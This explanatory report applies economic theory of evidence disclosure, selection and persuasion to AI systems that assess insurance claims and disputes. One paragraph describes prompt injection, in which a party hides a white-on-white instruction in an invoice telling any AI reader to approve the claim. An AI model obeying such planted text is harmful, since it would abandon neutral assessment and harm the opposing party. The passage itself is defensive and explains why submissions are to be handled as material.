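# How a neutral AI assessor should weigh evidence chosen by interested parties

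## The assessor, the parties and the evidence they control

Many decisions depend on information from people who want a particular outcome. A court hears from the two sides of a lawsuit, and an insurer hears first from the customer who hopes to be paid. Economists and political scientists have studied for decades what such a decision-maker can safely conclude. AI systems now do some of the reading and part of the deciding, so the question applies to them too. In this report, the assessor is the neutral decision-maker, and a party is anyone who submits material and gains from a particular verdict.

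Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* promotes a claims system that the insurer launched in Australia in July 2025. In its example, a storm cuts the power to Laura's home in Adelaide for 20 hours, and AUD 250 worth of food goes bad. She files a claim online. Seven AI agents process it, each with its own task. Among other things, they check that the policy covers spoiled food, that there was a storm, and that nothing suggests fraud. The last agent writes a summary for a human employee, who decides whether to pay. All of this takes less than five minutes.

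Laura knows what was in the refrigerator, whether it really spoiled and whether half of it was already past its date. None of the seven agents can see any of this. The weather is easy to confirm, unlike the contents of the refrigerator, because the weather record does not come from Laura. Suppose that the insurer refuses to pay and a separate AI assessor has to settle the dispute. The insurer becomes a party too, with private knowledge such as notes of a phone call or an inspector's report that it would prefer not to produce. Apart from the weather record, the assessor sees only what the parties choose to submit.

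### Where AI assessors are in use

Insurers have gone furthest in automating assessment. Allianz processed 49.7% of its German pet insurance claims fully automatically in 2025, according to its *For People. For Pets. For Trust*, while in the Australian food-spoilage system potential rejections go to experienced human handlers. In the United States, *Artificial Intelligence*, a page from the NAIC, the association of state insurance regulators, reports that 92% of 93 health insurers surveyed used AI or machine learning, planned to use it or planned to explore it. The NAIC's *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis* (2025) gives an "in production" figure of 62% for claims adjudication and 29% for prior authorization, the approval that an insurer grants before treatment. Regulators are still developing their tools, and as of March 2026 twelve states were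 piloting a common method for examining insurers' AI systems. KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) reviews the federal and state protections for patients.

The use of AI in arbitration is at an earlier stage than its publicity suggests. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association's *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025) announced a system, trained on past construction awards, for two-party construction disputes decided on documents alone. Both sides must opt in. The association's *AI Arbitrator* describes the procedure: the parties correct the AI's summaries of their submissions, the AI analyses the issues and drafts an award, and a human arbitrator revises and issues it. The parties never see the draft or the analysis of the key issues. The association advertises "early results" of 20–25% faster resolution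 and cost savings of 35% or more, but Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) found that the system had issued no awards as of March 2026, so those figures can be based on a few finished cases at most. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* reports that the association still expects to extend the tool to consumer and employment disputes.

In the courts, AI mostly supports human judges. Suttle (2026), in *Judge Dread?*, lists IBM's work with German regional courts on systems for tasks from case management to drafting judgments, British plans for AI assistants in the Crown Courts, and research suggesting that 60% of US judges use AI tools in their judicial work. But courts in Quebec annulled an arbitration award that appeared to be largely AI-drafted. Discussing a Canadian ruling of this kind, Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line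 Questions* questions how anyone could tell that an arbitrator had relied too much on AI if the draft contained no glaring mistakes, such as invented citations.

The same situation arises outside law and insurance. A scientist who submits a paper to an AI reviewer wants it accepted and knows which experiments failed. When one AI model grades another's answers, the graded model may have been trained to earn high grades, which puts it in the position of a party even if it doesn't want anything.

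### Selecting, wording and instructing

Parties have different means of moving an assessor, and a defence against one of them may do nothing against another.

Hard evidence is material that a party can withhold but cannot fake. An authentic test result is the standard example, and for the sake of argument Laura's photographs can count as another. Laura might photograph the shelf of ruined meat and leave out the shelf of tinned goods that survived. A check for forgery would find nothing wrong, because every picture is genuine. It helps to ask what else someone in Laura's position could probably show, and why she submitted only these pictures. Readers do not always do this. *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* (2026), a theoretical paper on opposed parties who own evidence, cites earlier work on journalism in which a selection of true observations distorts the beliefs of people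 who don't correct for the selection.

A soft claim is a statement that the assessor cannot check, such as Laura's assurance that the freezer was full. If a claimant with a bad case would have said the same thing just as readily, the statement deserves no weight, however well Laura puts it. The parties can also frame the same fact differently. In their letters, the customer describes 20 hours without power as "most of a day" and the insurer describes it as "less than a day", and both are accurate. An assessor can restate the fact in neutral terms (20 hours) and weigh only that.

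A party can also submit text addressed to the AI assessor itself. A language model receives both its instructions and its evidence as text, and can confuse them. For example, someone could add a line to an invoice, in white type on a white page, that tells any AI reading the document to approve the claim. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Skepticism about the party's honesty is not enough of a defence, because the line contains no statement about the food that could be true or false, and because an assessor that has obeyed the line is no longer weighing evidence. Engineers have to build the system so that it treats whatever a party submits as material to examine and never as instructions. If the system then finds such a line, the line may be evidence about the party who put it there.

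### What neutrality requires

A neutral assessor has no stake in which party wins, and it loses only when it is wrong. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives a judge these incentives, with a payoff of 1 for convicting a guilty defendant or acquitting an innocent one and 0 for either mistake. Such a judge should convict when the probability of guilt is at least one half. If a wrongful conviction were nine times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, the threshold would rise to 90%. The judge would still be neutral, because the only losses would come from errors.

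For an assessor that gives a graded answer, Little (2023), in *Bayesian explanations for persuasion*, uses a squared loss. Let a be the answer, between 0 and 1, and let q be the probability that the claim is true, given everything the assessor has seen. The expected loss is

q(1 − a)² + (1 − q)a²

and it is smallest when a = q. The best policy is therefore to report one's actual belief. Shading the answer toward either party, out of sympathy or to split the difference, only adds to the expected loss.

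A neutral assessor should not take submissions at face value, even if it does so for both sides. Little's analysis explains why. Suppose a party always wants the assessor's estimate, a, to be higher, whatever the truth, and can say anything without penalty. If some message raised the estimate, parties with bad cases would send it as eagerly as parties with good ones. The message would then not distinguish good cases from bad, so a rational assessor's estimate should not move. Taking submissions at face value is also unfair, because it rewards whichever party is more willing to exaggerate.

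An assessor can also run a related check on itself. As Little proves, a rational receiver's belief, averaged over all the possible messages, must equal the belief held beforehand. If one possible message would raise the estimate, another must lower it. An assessor whose opinion of a claim improves whenever the claimant sends a message, regardless of what it contains, is making an error that it could have predicted.

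An assessor with no stake in a dispute may still favour one side. Federico Ast, William George and Robert Dean tested this on 99 customer disputes from Lemon, a Latin American cryptocurrency exchange, and published the results in Wolters Kluwer's *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI*. With identical files and instructions, ChatGPT 5.5 ruled for the consumer in 3 cases and Claude Opus 4.7 in 14. The next version, Claude Opus 4.8, disagreed with Opus 4.7 in 11 cases, and in ten of those it ruled for the company instead of the consumer. In one, a customer disputed a charge of about USD 60 on a card that had been dormant since 2022, and the company produced no authentication evidence. The older version treated this as a strong sign of fraud. The newer one accepted that the company's defence was weak but held that the customer still had to prove the claim. The two versions disagreed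 about the burden of proof, the rule that determines who loses when the evidence does not settle the matter. All three researchers hold positions at Kleros, a company that resolves such disputes with panels of human jurors, so they have an interest in the finding. The experiment does not show which rulings were correct, but it does show that the choice of model changed who won some cases, even though no model stood to gain money from them.

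### Weighing evidence in odds

Bayes' rule describes how a belief should change when an observation comes in. Its simplest form uses odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after the observation = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the observation is if the claim is true than if it is false. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

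In Kamenica and Gentzkow's main example, a prosecutor wants a conviction in every case, and 30% of defendants are guilty, so the odds of guilt start at 3 to 7. The prosecutor chooses what kind of investigation to run but must report the result honestly. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that returns a guilty finding for every guilty defendant and for three out of seven innocent ones. The likelihood ratio of a guilty finding is then 1 divided by 3/7, or 7/3. Multiplying the starting odds of 3/7 by 7/3 gives odds of 1 to 1, so after a guilty finding, guilt is as likely as innocence, which in the model is just enough for the judge to convict.

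Out of 100 defendants, the investigation produces a guilty finding for all 30 who are guilty and for 30 of the 70 who are innocent. The judge convicts these 60 people, despite knowing that the prosecutor designed the investigation to produce convictions. The judge decides 70 cases correctly, with 30 convictions and 40 acquittals, which is the same number as if the judge had ignored the investigation and acquitted everyone. The entire benefit of the investigation therefore goes to the prosecutor, even though the judge reasons correctly and nobody lies.

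A judge who received the same guilty finding but believed that the investigation never errs would be certain of guilt, while the better-informed judge would consider guilt and innocence equally likely. The assessor observes both the evidence and the fact that an interested party chose to produce it and show it, so the likelihood ratio has to cover both. For Laura's photograph, the ratio compares how probable it is that Laura would send such a picture if the claim were honest with how probable it is if the claim were inflated. If almost anyone can find something rotten to photograph, that ratio is close to 1, even though the food in the picture is spoiled.

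This is hard to apply in practice. The judge in Kamenica and Gentzkow's model sees how the prosecutor set up the investigation, but real assessors seldom do, so they have to guess what a party with a bad case would have submitted. Much of the theory concerns how good that guess can be, which depends on what the party is able to do.

### Three models of what a party can do

In models of *cheap talk*, a party can send any message without penalty and nobody can verify it, so messages carry information only to the extent that the party and the assessor want the same thing. In Little's version, a party reports honestly only if it cares at least as much about the assessor reaching the right answer as about the assessor reaching a favourable one.

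In a *disclosure game*, a party holds hard evidence and can reveal it or withhold it, but cannot lie about it. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (2026), which gives judges and opposing counsel as an example, finds that each party reveals evidence that is favourable enough and withholds the rest. Because the assessor knows this, it can treat a party's silence as bad news, which is the first step in a chain of reasoning called unraveling.

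In *Bayesian persuasion*, the party fixes in advance how information will be produced, such as which tests to run, and must report the results, whatever they are. The prosecutor's investigation is an example.

Laura's file could contain all three. The statement that the freezer was full is cheap talk. The grocery receipts belong to a disclosure game because Laura can choose whether to submit them. If the insurer has a published procedure for inspecting spoiled food and must hand over every inspector's report, designing that procedure is Bayesian persuasion.

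## What an assessor should infer when a party stays silent

Laura has sent photographs of the spoiled food but no grocery receipts, and the insurer has sent a letter of refusal but no inspector's report. An assessor has to decide whether either gap means anything. In 1981, two economists argued that if a party could have produced a piece of evidence and didn't, the assessor should assume the evidence is as bad for that party as it could be. Later work has kept this logic but softened the conclusion, mainly because the party may never have had the evidence.

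### The unraveling argument

Suppose a product has a quality level from 1 to 5, and all five levels are equally common. The seller knows the level and can either prove it, at no cost, or say nothing. The seller wants the buyer's estimate to be as high as possible, and the buyer wants it to be accurate.

If every seller said nothing, the buyer would estimate the average level, which is 3. Sellers with levels 4 and 5 can do better than that, so they prove their levels. The remaining sellers have levels 1, 2 and 3, with an average of 2, so the seller with level 3 now gains by disclosing too. That leaves levels 1 and 2, with an average of 1.5, so the seller with level 2 also discloses and only the seller with level 1 stays silent. A buyer who follows this reasoning to the end takes silence to mean level 1, and a seller who expects this discloses any higher level.

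Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, applies the argument to boxes of apples. A box holds up to 100 apples, and the seller knows how many are inside. If the seller puts no number on the box, a buyer can conclude that it is empty, because a seller with even three apples could have written "at least three". Similarly, if the label reads "at least six", the buyer can conclude that the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven". To draw these conclusions, the buyer needs to know only what the seller wants and could have proved, and needs no experience with this seller. Where proof is free, then, a law against lying is enough to bring out the truth, and a law that compels disclosure adds nothing.

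Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) reaches the same result for a salesman who can report or conceal each of several pieces of data. The result requires the buyer to respond sensibly to whatever the salesman reports. Without that condition, the model has another solution, in which the buyer has resolved to ignore the salesman, who therefore reports nothing useful. Milgrom sets this solution aside because a real buyer would hardly ignore precise information. In the remaining solution, the buyer shows "extreme skepticism". Within the model, this skepticism doesn't harm sellers with good products, because they have all already proved the quality of what they sell.

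### Five assumptions

The chain holds only if disclosure is free, the party cannot fake evidence, and the assessor reasons correctly, knows what the party wants, and knows that the party has the information.

Suppose that, in the example, proof costs the seller as much as 0.75 of a quality level is worth. If only sellers with levels 1 and 2 stay silent, a seller with level 2 could raise the buyer's estimate from 1.5 to 2 by disclosing, but this gain of 0.5 doesn't cover the cost. The buyer can then infer from silence only that the level is 1 or 2. Grossman mentions a doctor who would have to give a patient years of medical training to explain a contribution to research on ulcers. When proof costs too much, a warranty can take its place. A seller who can't show that a car is well built can still promise to pay if it breaks down, and buyers can treat a refusal to offer a full warranty much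 as they would treat silence.

If sellers could fake evidence, all of them would show a certificate for level 5, and the buyer would learn nothing from it.

An assessor who doesn't know what a party wants cannot tell whether silence should raise or lower the estimate. Suppose the party is equally likely to want a high estimate or a low one. It hides levels 1 and 2 if it wants a high estimate and levels 4 and 5 if it wants a low one, so the estimate after silence stays at 3. Even a party with an obvious goal can have a good reason to withhold favorable evidence. *Silence is Safest* (Bond and Zeng, 2018) cites research in which the restaurants with the highest hygiene ratings did not disclose them, while restaurants with fairly good ratings did, to stand out from worse ones. A diner who took silence as a sign of poor hygiene would have misjudged the top-rated restaurants.

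In a dispute over money, the parties' motives are usually clear, but the assessor has less reason to assume that a silent party has the information. Milgrom acknowledges that his model in effect lets the buyer verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". He suggests making the number of pieces of data random and unverifiable, but does not pursue the idea.

### When the party may have nothing to show

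Laura may have thrown the receipts away, and no document can prove that she doesn't have them. Dye built this possibility into a disclosure game in 1985, and *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* uses the same approach. The party is informed with probability p, meaning it has evidence it could show. Otherwise it has none and must stay silent. An informed party can disclose its evidence or pretend to have none.

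An informed party discloses only if its evidence is good enough. Call the quality that the evidence would prove the signal, let t be the lowest signal that the party would disclose, and let F(t) be the chance that an informed party's signal falls below t. The assessor's estimate after silence is then

[(1 − p) × prior mean + p × F(t) × mean of signals below t] ÷ [1 − p + p × F(t)]

The prior mean is the assessor's estimate before anyone submits evidence. The first term in the numerator covers parties that have no evidence, the second covers parties that are hiding it, and the denominator is the total probability of silence. To find t, consider a party whose signal is exactly at the threshold. It gets an estimate of t if it discloses and the estimate in the formula if it doesn't. These two must be equal, so t is also the assessor's estimate after silence.

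Suppose that quality can fall anywhere between 0 and 1 with equal probability. Then F(t) is simply t, the mean of signals below t is t/2, and the prior mean is 1/2. Setting the formula equal to t and rearranging gives

pt² + 2(1 − p)t − (1 − p) = 0

with the solution t = √(1 − p) ÷ (1 + √(1 − p)). For p = 0.5, t is about 0.41. For p = 0.9 it is about 0.24, and for p = 0.99 about 0.09.

The estimate falls as p rises because more of the silent parties are hiding something, and what they hide is worse. Out of 1,000 parties with p = 0.5, 500 have nothing to show and about 207 withhold signals below 0.41. About 29% of the silent parties are therefore hiding something, and the signals they hide average 0.21. With p = 0.9, only 100 parties have nothing to show and about 216 are hiding something, which is 68% of the silent parties. The signals they hide average 0.12, because the assessor now reads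 silence more harshly and parties with middling evidence disclose it to avoid that reading. As p approaches 1, the estimate falls toward 0, as in the original unraveling argument.

The assessor underestimates parties that really have no evidence. Their average quality is 0.5, but when p is 0.9 the assessor puts them at 0.24. The assessor has reasoned correctly, and its estimate is right on average across all silent parties. But it can't give honest parties with no evidence a separate estimate from parties hiding bad evidence, because neither group submits anything.

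The value of p depends on the piece of evidence. People often throw away grocery receipts, so Laura's silence about them should count only a little against her. If an inspector visited the house, the insurer almost certainly has a report, so its silence about the report should count a good deal against it. A neutral assessor can apply the same formula to both sides and still draw very different inferences from their silence.

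### How people read silence in experiments

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested the unraveling argument in a laboratory. Evidence from real markets is hard to interpret because, as they point out, several causes could explain why many restaurants posted their hygiene grades only when they had to and many universities publicized only the rankings in which they did well. The experiment removed most of these causes by ensuring that senders always had the information, disclosure was free, lying was impossible, and everyone knew what senders wanted. If unraveling still failed, the likely cause was how people reasoned.

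In the main sessions, 324 people at Harvard Business School each played 45 rounds in changing pairs. In each round a computer drew a secret number from 1 to 5 and showed it to one player, the sender, who could report it truthfully or say nothing. The other player, the receiver, then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for closer guesses, and senders earned more for higher guesses. In some sessions players learned the true number after every round. Jin and colleagues also ran sessions without this feedback for 212 people at New York University (NYU). The table covers the sessions in which players switched between roles at random.

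| | Harvard, no feedback | NYU, no feedback | Harvard, with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure rate for a 1 | 10.7% | 6.1% | 11.2% |
| Disclosure rate for a 2 | 42.6% | 39.8% | 50.2% |
| Disclosure rate for a 3 | 77.9% | 86.0% | 84.8% |
| Disclosure rate for a 4 | 92.6% | 97.7% | 95.6% |
| Disclosure rate for a 5 | 92.9% | 97.2% | 94.9% |
| Average guess after silence | 2.28 | 2.08 | 1.90 |
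| Average true number after silence | 1.80 | 1.63 | 1.68 |

In theory, senders should disclose every number above 1, and receivers should guess 1 after silence. But senders withheld about half or more of their 2s, and receivers without feedback guessed almost half a point too high after silence. A guess of 1 would still have been too low, because some silent senders had a 2 or a 3. In another group, whose players kept the same role throughout, Jin and colleagues calculate that the best guess after silence was about 1.6, while receivers guessed 2.24 on average. An assessor facing these senders should have been more skeptical than the receivers but less skeptical than the theory recommends.

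The senders understood the receivers well. A sender with a 2 who stayed silent could expect a guess above 2, so concealing it was the better choice, and the senders' predictions of the average guess were close to the truth. The receivers were worse at predicting the senders. In the Harvard group without feedback, they believed that senders had disclosed 28% of the 2s, when the true figure was 43%, so they overestimated how many silent senders had a number as high as 2. These players took both roles, and although they concealed low numbers as senders, as receivers they did not suspect others enough of doing the same. In the group with fixed roles, Jin and colleagues had players make one more decision at ten times the usual stakes, and the receivers' losses did not fall significantly.

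The 2018 revision of the working paper by Jin and colleagues estimates how much weight receivers gave to a fully naive belief, under which silence conveys nothing and all five numbers remain equally likely. In the two groups without feedback, the weight was between 3% and 59%. The range is wide because receivers could guess only in steps of a half, so many different beliefs led to the same guess. The estimates for individuals are more informative, and show that most were close to either fully naive or not naive at all. With feedback, the weight on the naive belief was at most 14%.

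Feedback improved receivers' guesses slowly. In the first 15 rounds, receivers who got feedback guessed 2.19 on average after silence, when the true average was 1.90. By the last 15 rounds they guessed 1.50, against a true average of 1.46. Players with fixed roles and no feedback still guessed 2.18 in the last 15 rounds, when the true average was 1.59. After round 45, Jin and colleagues also showed players how often everyone in their session had reported and withheld each number, which is the information a receiver needs to work out the right guess. Guesses did not improve over the next five rounds.

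Most of the players were undergraduates, and a language model may read silence differently. But someone who settles disputes is usually like the players who got no feedback, because a party that successfully hides a document rarely reveals it after the case closes.

### When public information makes silence look better

An assessor often has some information that no party controls, such as the weather record in Laura's case. Chen and Jin (2026), in *When Public Signals Backfire*, find that having this information can leave the assessor knowing less overall.

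In their model, receivers are partly naive about silence and also see a public signal correlated with the sender's private information. Chen and Jin tested the model in a laboratory experiment that varied the strength of the correlation. Senders disclosed less when the public signal was more favourable, and receivers' guesses after silence rose toward the signal.

An example with invented figures shows how the harm arises. Suppose the true number is 3 and a receiver would guess 2.2 after silence. The sender discloses, and the receiver learns the exact number. If a noisy public signal then points to 4 and raises the receiver's guess after silence to 3.3, the sender no longer has a reason to disclose, and the receiver is left with a rough hint instead of the exact number.

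The loss in Chen and Jin is largest when the signal's correlation with the number is intermediate. A signal with almost no correlation barely changes how receivers interpret silence, and a nearly perfect one lets them infer the number even if the sender stays silent. An intermediate signal is strong enough to make the sender willing to stay silent but too noisy to replace the evidence the sender would otherwise have disclosed.

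The weather record may well be a signal of this middling kind. A confirmed power cut of 20 hours makes it plausible that food went bad, and an assessor who finds the claim plausible may stop wondering about the receipts. But the record doesn't show how much food was in the refrigerator, and an assessor should not let it excuse silence about the amount. A fully skeptical receiver who knew that the sender had the information would avoid this problem, because they would take silence to mean the lowest number whatever the public signal was. Public information also does not always suppress disclosure. In the stock-market model in *Disclosing to Informed Traders* (Banerjee, Marinovic and Smith, 2023), it can lead a company's manager to disclose more.

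### When the choice to disclose misleads

In the models so far, a party that disclosed its evidence settled the matter. Real evidence is usually less conclusive, and the assessor may then infer something from a party's choice to show it. Bull and Watson (2017), in *Statistical Evidence and the Problem of Robust Litigation*, explain why this is risky.

Bull and Watson's example is a defendant on trial for robbing a store at 10:00 p.m. The defendant has a surveillance video showing them at a stadium 20 miles away at 9:20 that evening. Someone who drove fast could have been in both places, so the video doesn't prove innocence. But it has what Bull and Watson call a face-value signal, because an innocent defendant is more likely than a guilty one to have such a video. The jury may also consider what kind of defendant would choose to show it, since a careful criminal might have walked past the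 camera on purpose.

Suppose that 60% of innocent defendants and 40% of guilty ones have such a video. At face value, the likelihood ratio is 1.5 in favour of innocence. If the jury believes that all innocent defendants with a video show it but only half of the guilty ones do, the ratio rises to 60% over 20%, or 3. If the jury believes that only half of the innocent ones show it but all of the guilty ones do, the ratio is 30% over 40%, or 0.75, and the video counts against the defendant.

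An innocent defendant may withhold a video for fear that the jury will interpret it unfavorably, while a guilty defendant may show it in the hope of a favorable interpretation. If the jury believes that innocent defendants are the ones who show such videos, it will lean toward acquitting the guilty defendant and hold the innocent defendant's silence against them. This can happen even when everyone reasons well, because the defendants and the jury have guessed wrong about each other.

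Grossman's apples do not have this problem, because the reasoning starts with a seller whose box is full, and that seller can never lose by proving it, whatever buyers think of sellers who disclose. The defendant has no such guarantee. Stronger evidence helps. If only 2% of guilty defendants could produce the video, even the hostile reading would leave a ratio of 15 in favour of innocence. More generally, Bull and Watson prove that hard evidence works reliably when the party's private knowledge adds little to what the evidence shows. When the party knows much more, some outcomes mislead the jury even though everyone is rational, and the possible loss is larger than what the evidence could have contributed at face value.

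Bull and Watson conclude that courts should sometimes exclude weak evidence even if it is relevant, which they see as support for Rules 403 and 404 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence. In some cases a court would do best to refuse a single weak document but admit two together. They also note that experienced judges and lawyers are more likely than jurors and first-time litigants to have accurate expectations of one another. An AI assessor that decides thousands of similar claims in the same way could give parties a chance to learn how it interprets their choices. But that consistency lasts only until the operator installs a new version, and in the Lemon disputes two successive versions of Claude disagreed about how much a company's missing evidence should count.

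### Estimating p

In Dye's model the assessor knows p. A real assessor has to guess it, and a wrong guess in either direction leads it to misjudge silent parties. Suppose p is really 0.5 but the assessor believes it is 0.9, and the parties know this. The assessor rates silent parties at 0.24 when their true average is about 0.43, and most of the parties this hurts have nothing to show. If p is really 0.9 and the assessor believes it is 0.5, it rates silent parties at 0.41 when their true average is about 0.27, and parties with bad evidence benefit.

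An assessor that is unsure about p can use its average value. If 0.5 and 0.9 seem equally likely, it should use p = 0.7 in the formula, which gives an estimate of about 0.35. This is slightly more generous than 0.33, the average of the estimates for 0.5 and 0.9, because parties that often have nothing to show are silent more often. This method works only if p is unrelated to the strength of the party's case. If honest claimants are more likely than dishonest ones to have receipts, a lack of receipts counts against the claimant even when nobody is hiding anything.

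Mistakes about the party's threshold matter much less. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* proves that, for a given p, the estimate after silence is lowest when the threshold equals the estimate. With p = 0.5, any threshold between 0.2 and 0.6 gives an estimate between 0.41 and 0.44. An assessor should therefore focus more on whether the party is likely to have the evidence than on where the party sets its threshold. The result also limits how harsh the assessor can reasonably be, since no belief about the threshold can justify an estimate below 0.41 if the assessor believes that p is 0.5.

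The assessor often only needs to know whether p is above or below a certain value. Suppose the odds in favour of Laura's claim are 4 to 1 before the assessor considers the missing receipts. Let p now be the chance that an honest customer would have receipts to send, and assume a customer with an inflated claim would have none that helped. The probability of silence is 1 − p if the claim is honest and 1 if it is inflated, so the likelihood ratio for silence is 1 − p. With p = 0.5, the odds fall to 2 to 1 and Laura still wins. With p = 0.9, they fall to 0.4 to 1 and she loses. The verdict changes at p = 0.75, so the assessor only has to decide whether more than three in four honest customers could produce receipts for the food in their refrigerator. That seems unlikely. For the insurer's missing report, the main uncertainty is whether an inspector ever came to the house, and Laura can answer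 that as well as the insurer can.

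## When a party picks its best pieces from many

Parties rarely stay completely silent. Laura sent photographs, but only of the ruined meat. Similarly, a company with twenty test reports on file can submit only the best three. An assessor can confirm that all three are genuine and still not know how much weight to give them, because that depends on the seventeen it hasn't seen.

### Three passes out of how many?

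Suppose a manufacturer wants an assessor to certify a product. A good product passes each test with probability 0.8 and a bad one with probability 0.5, independently of the other tests. Before seeing any results, the assessor thinks the product is equally likely to be good or bad. The manufacturer submits three passing results.

If the manufacturer ran only three tests, the likelihood ratio is (0.8 ÷ 0.5)³, or 4.1, and the product has an 80% chance of being good. An assessor who takes the three passes at face value gets the same result.

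Suppose the manufacturer ran five tests and submits three passes whenever it has at least three. The submission shows only that at least three of the five tests passed. A good product does this 94% of the time and a bad one 50% of the time, so the ratio is 1.9 and the probability falls to 65%. With ten tests, a good product almost always yields at least three passes, but a bad one does so 95% of the time. The ratio is then 1.06 and the probability is 51%, so the assessor learns almost nothing from the three certificates, even though they are authentic.

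If the manufacturer shows all ten results and eight are passes, each pass multiplies the odds by 1.6 and each failure multiplies them by 0.4. The ratio is 1.6⁸ × 0.4², or 6.9, and the probability is 87%. A file with two failures can be much better evidence than a file with none, because the number of pieces a party could have shown matters as much as what it showed.

*A study in the pragmatics of persuasion* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2006) gives an example of this from ordinary conversation. Someone who knows how ten people will vote mentions that three of them support candidate A. If the speaker is a friend making conversation, this suggests that A is ahead, because a friend would pick typical voters, but it is a weak argument if the speaker wants you to believe that A will win.

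If the assessor knows that the manufacturer ran ten tests and could have submitted all ten results, the unraveling argument applies. Each missing result counts as a failure, so eight passes on their own give the same 87%. Weighing the evidence becomes difficult when the assessor doesn't know the total, or when a page limit or lack of time keeps the party from showing everything.

An assessor that doesn't know how many tests were run should average the chance of getting at least three passes over the possible totals. Suppose three, five and ten tests seem equally likely. A good product then yields at least three passes 82% of the time and a bad one 52% of the time, which gives a ratio of 1.6 and a 61% probability that the product is good. Averaging the ratios for the three totals would give 2.3, which is too high because manufacturers that ran many tests are more likely to have three passes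 to show, and so make up more than a third of those who submit them.

### Records that a party can cut at one end

Sometimes a party can leave out evidence only in a particular way. New hedge funds often trade with their own money before they approach outside investors, who don't know when the trading began. A manager can drop the oldest returns and present the rest as the whole record, but can't remove a bad week from the middle. Jiang (2019) works out what a manager will show and what an investor should believe in *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces*.

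In the model, each week's return is high or low, and a successful fund has more high weeks than an unsuccessful one. At face value, only the surplus of high weeks over low ones matters, so it seems the manager should start the record wherever that surplus is largest. If the returns run, from oldest to newest, low, low, high, low, high, high, the largest surplus is two, which the manager gets by showing either the last two weeks or the last four.

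Jiang proves that the manager shows at least the longer of these two, the last four weeks. Managers with short records cannot produce the longer version, so if managers with long records used the shorter one, it would attract more suspicion than the longer one. Managers who can show the longer version therefore do.

Managers sometimes include low returns from the start of the record that they could have dropped. If everyone with a poor record showed nothing, investors would think so badly of a fund with no record that a manager with a single low week would do better to show it. In the model's solution, managers vary in how many low early weeks they include, and investors ignore these extra weeks up to a limit.

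Investors have reason to doubt a record of any length, because the full record may be longer. Suppose that a successful fund has high returns in 80% of weeks, an unsuccessful one in 20%, and the two kinds are equally common. Taken at face value, a record with three more high weeks than low ones would then mean a 98% chance that the fund is successful. If full records last nine weeks on average, Jiang's formula reduces this to 92%. If they last 99 weeks on average, it falls to 58%, because most successful funds could then show a surplus of high weeks much larger than three. When investors expect full records to be longer, they think less of every manager, including those who have dropped nothing.

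### When selected data are better than random data

Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2018), in *Strategic Sample Selection*, show that an assessor should not always prefer a random sample to a selected one of the same size. They compare an evaluator who sees a few random measurements with one who sees the same number of measurements, chosen as the highest from a larger set. The second evaluator knows how large the set was.

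Suppose a test score equals a student's ability plus a normally distributed random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. If the student takes the test ten times and submits the best score, it will be about 15 points too high on average. An examiner who knows about the ten attempts can subtract the 15 points. The remaining error has a standard deviation of only about 6 points, because the best of ten normal draws varies less than a single draw. The examiner therefore learns more about the student's ability from the best score than from one score picked at random.

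The result depends on how often very large errors occur. Exponential errors produce big overestimates more often, so picking the best of ten raises the standard deviation from 10 to about 12, which harms the examiner. A distribution called the Gumbel falls in between. Selection shifts its scores without changing their spread, so the examiner neither gains nor loses, and a researcher who pays for extra measurements to select from them wastes the money.

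These theorems don't cover tests with only two outcomes, but the manufacturer's example can behave the same way. In the table, the manufacturer always submits its three best results. The assessor knows how many tests the manufacturer ran and certifies the product if it is more likely to be good than bad.

| Tests run | Likelihood ratio of three passes | Probability of a good product after three passes | Correct verdicts overall |
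|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.1 | 80% | 70% |
| 4 | 2.6 | 72% | 75% |
| 5 | 1.9 | 65% | 72% |
| 10 | 1.06 | 51% | 53% |

Three passes become weaker evidence as the number of tests grows, but the assessor makes more correct decisions with four or five tests than with three. The improvement comes from the manufacturers that cannot show three passes. With four tests, their products must have failed at least two, which is a much worse sign than failing one of three. By ten tests, almost every bad product passes at least three, and the advantage is gone. An assessor that saw all ten results would be right 85% of the time.

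The benefit in the table requires the assessor to know how many tests there were. Uncertainty about this number tends to hurt the assessor, though Di Tillio and colleagues find that a selected sample can still beat a random one. Selection can even help an assessor that doesn't know it took place, if the assessor starts out strongly inclined to reject. Such an assessor wrongly rejects many good cases, and selected data can correct more of these errors than they add by letting bad cases through. An assessor may also want to allow selection because it gives researchers a reason to collect more data.

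### Rules announced in advance

So far the assessor has interpreted whatever the parties submitted. It could also announce beforehand which submissions it will accept and keep to that rule. Economists call this commitment.

Glazer and Rubinstein study a speaker who knows five facts, each equally likely to support the speaker's case or not, so there are 32 equally likely combinations. The listener wants to accept the case if at least three facts support it. The speaker can show only two facts, both of them supportive.

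If the listener accepts any two supportive facts, it makes an error whenever exactly two facts support the speaker, which is the case in 10 of the 32 combinations. The listener can do better by numbering the facts and accepting only two neighbouring facts, such as 2 and 3. It then makes five errors. It wrongly accepts four combinations and wrongly rejects one, in which facts 1, 3 and 5 support the speaker.

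The best rule divides the facts into two groups, {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5}, and accepts two supportive facts only if they come from the same group. Any three facts must include two from the same group, so every speaker who deserves to win can do so. The listener errs only when exactly two facts support the speaker and both are in the same group, which occurs in four combinations.

No rule does better. Ten combinations have exactly three supportive facts. For each one, the listener must either wrongly reject the speaker who has it or accept some pair of facts in it, and so wrongly accept the speaker who has only that pair. Each pair belongs to just three of the ten combinations, so three errors can cover at most nine of them, and any rule must make at least four.

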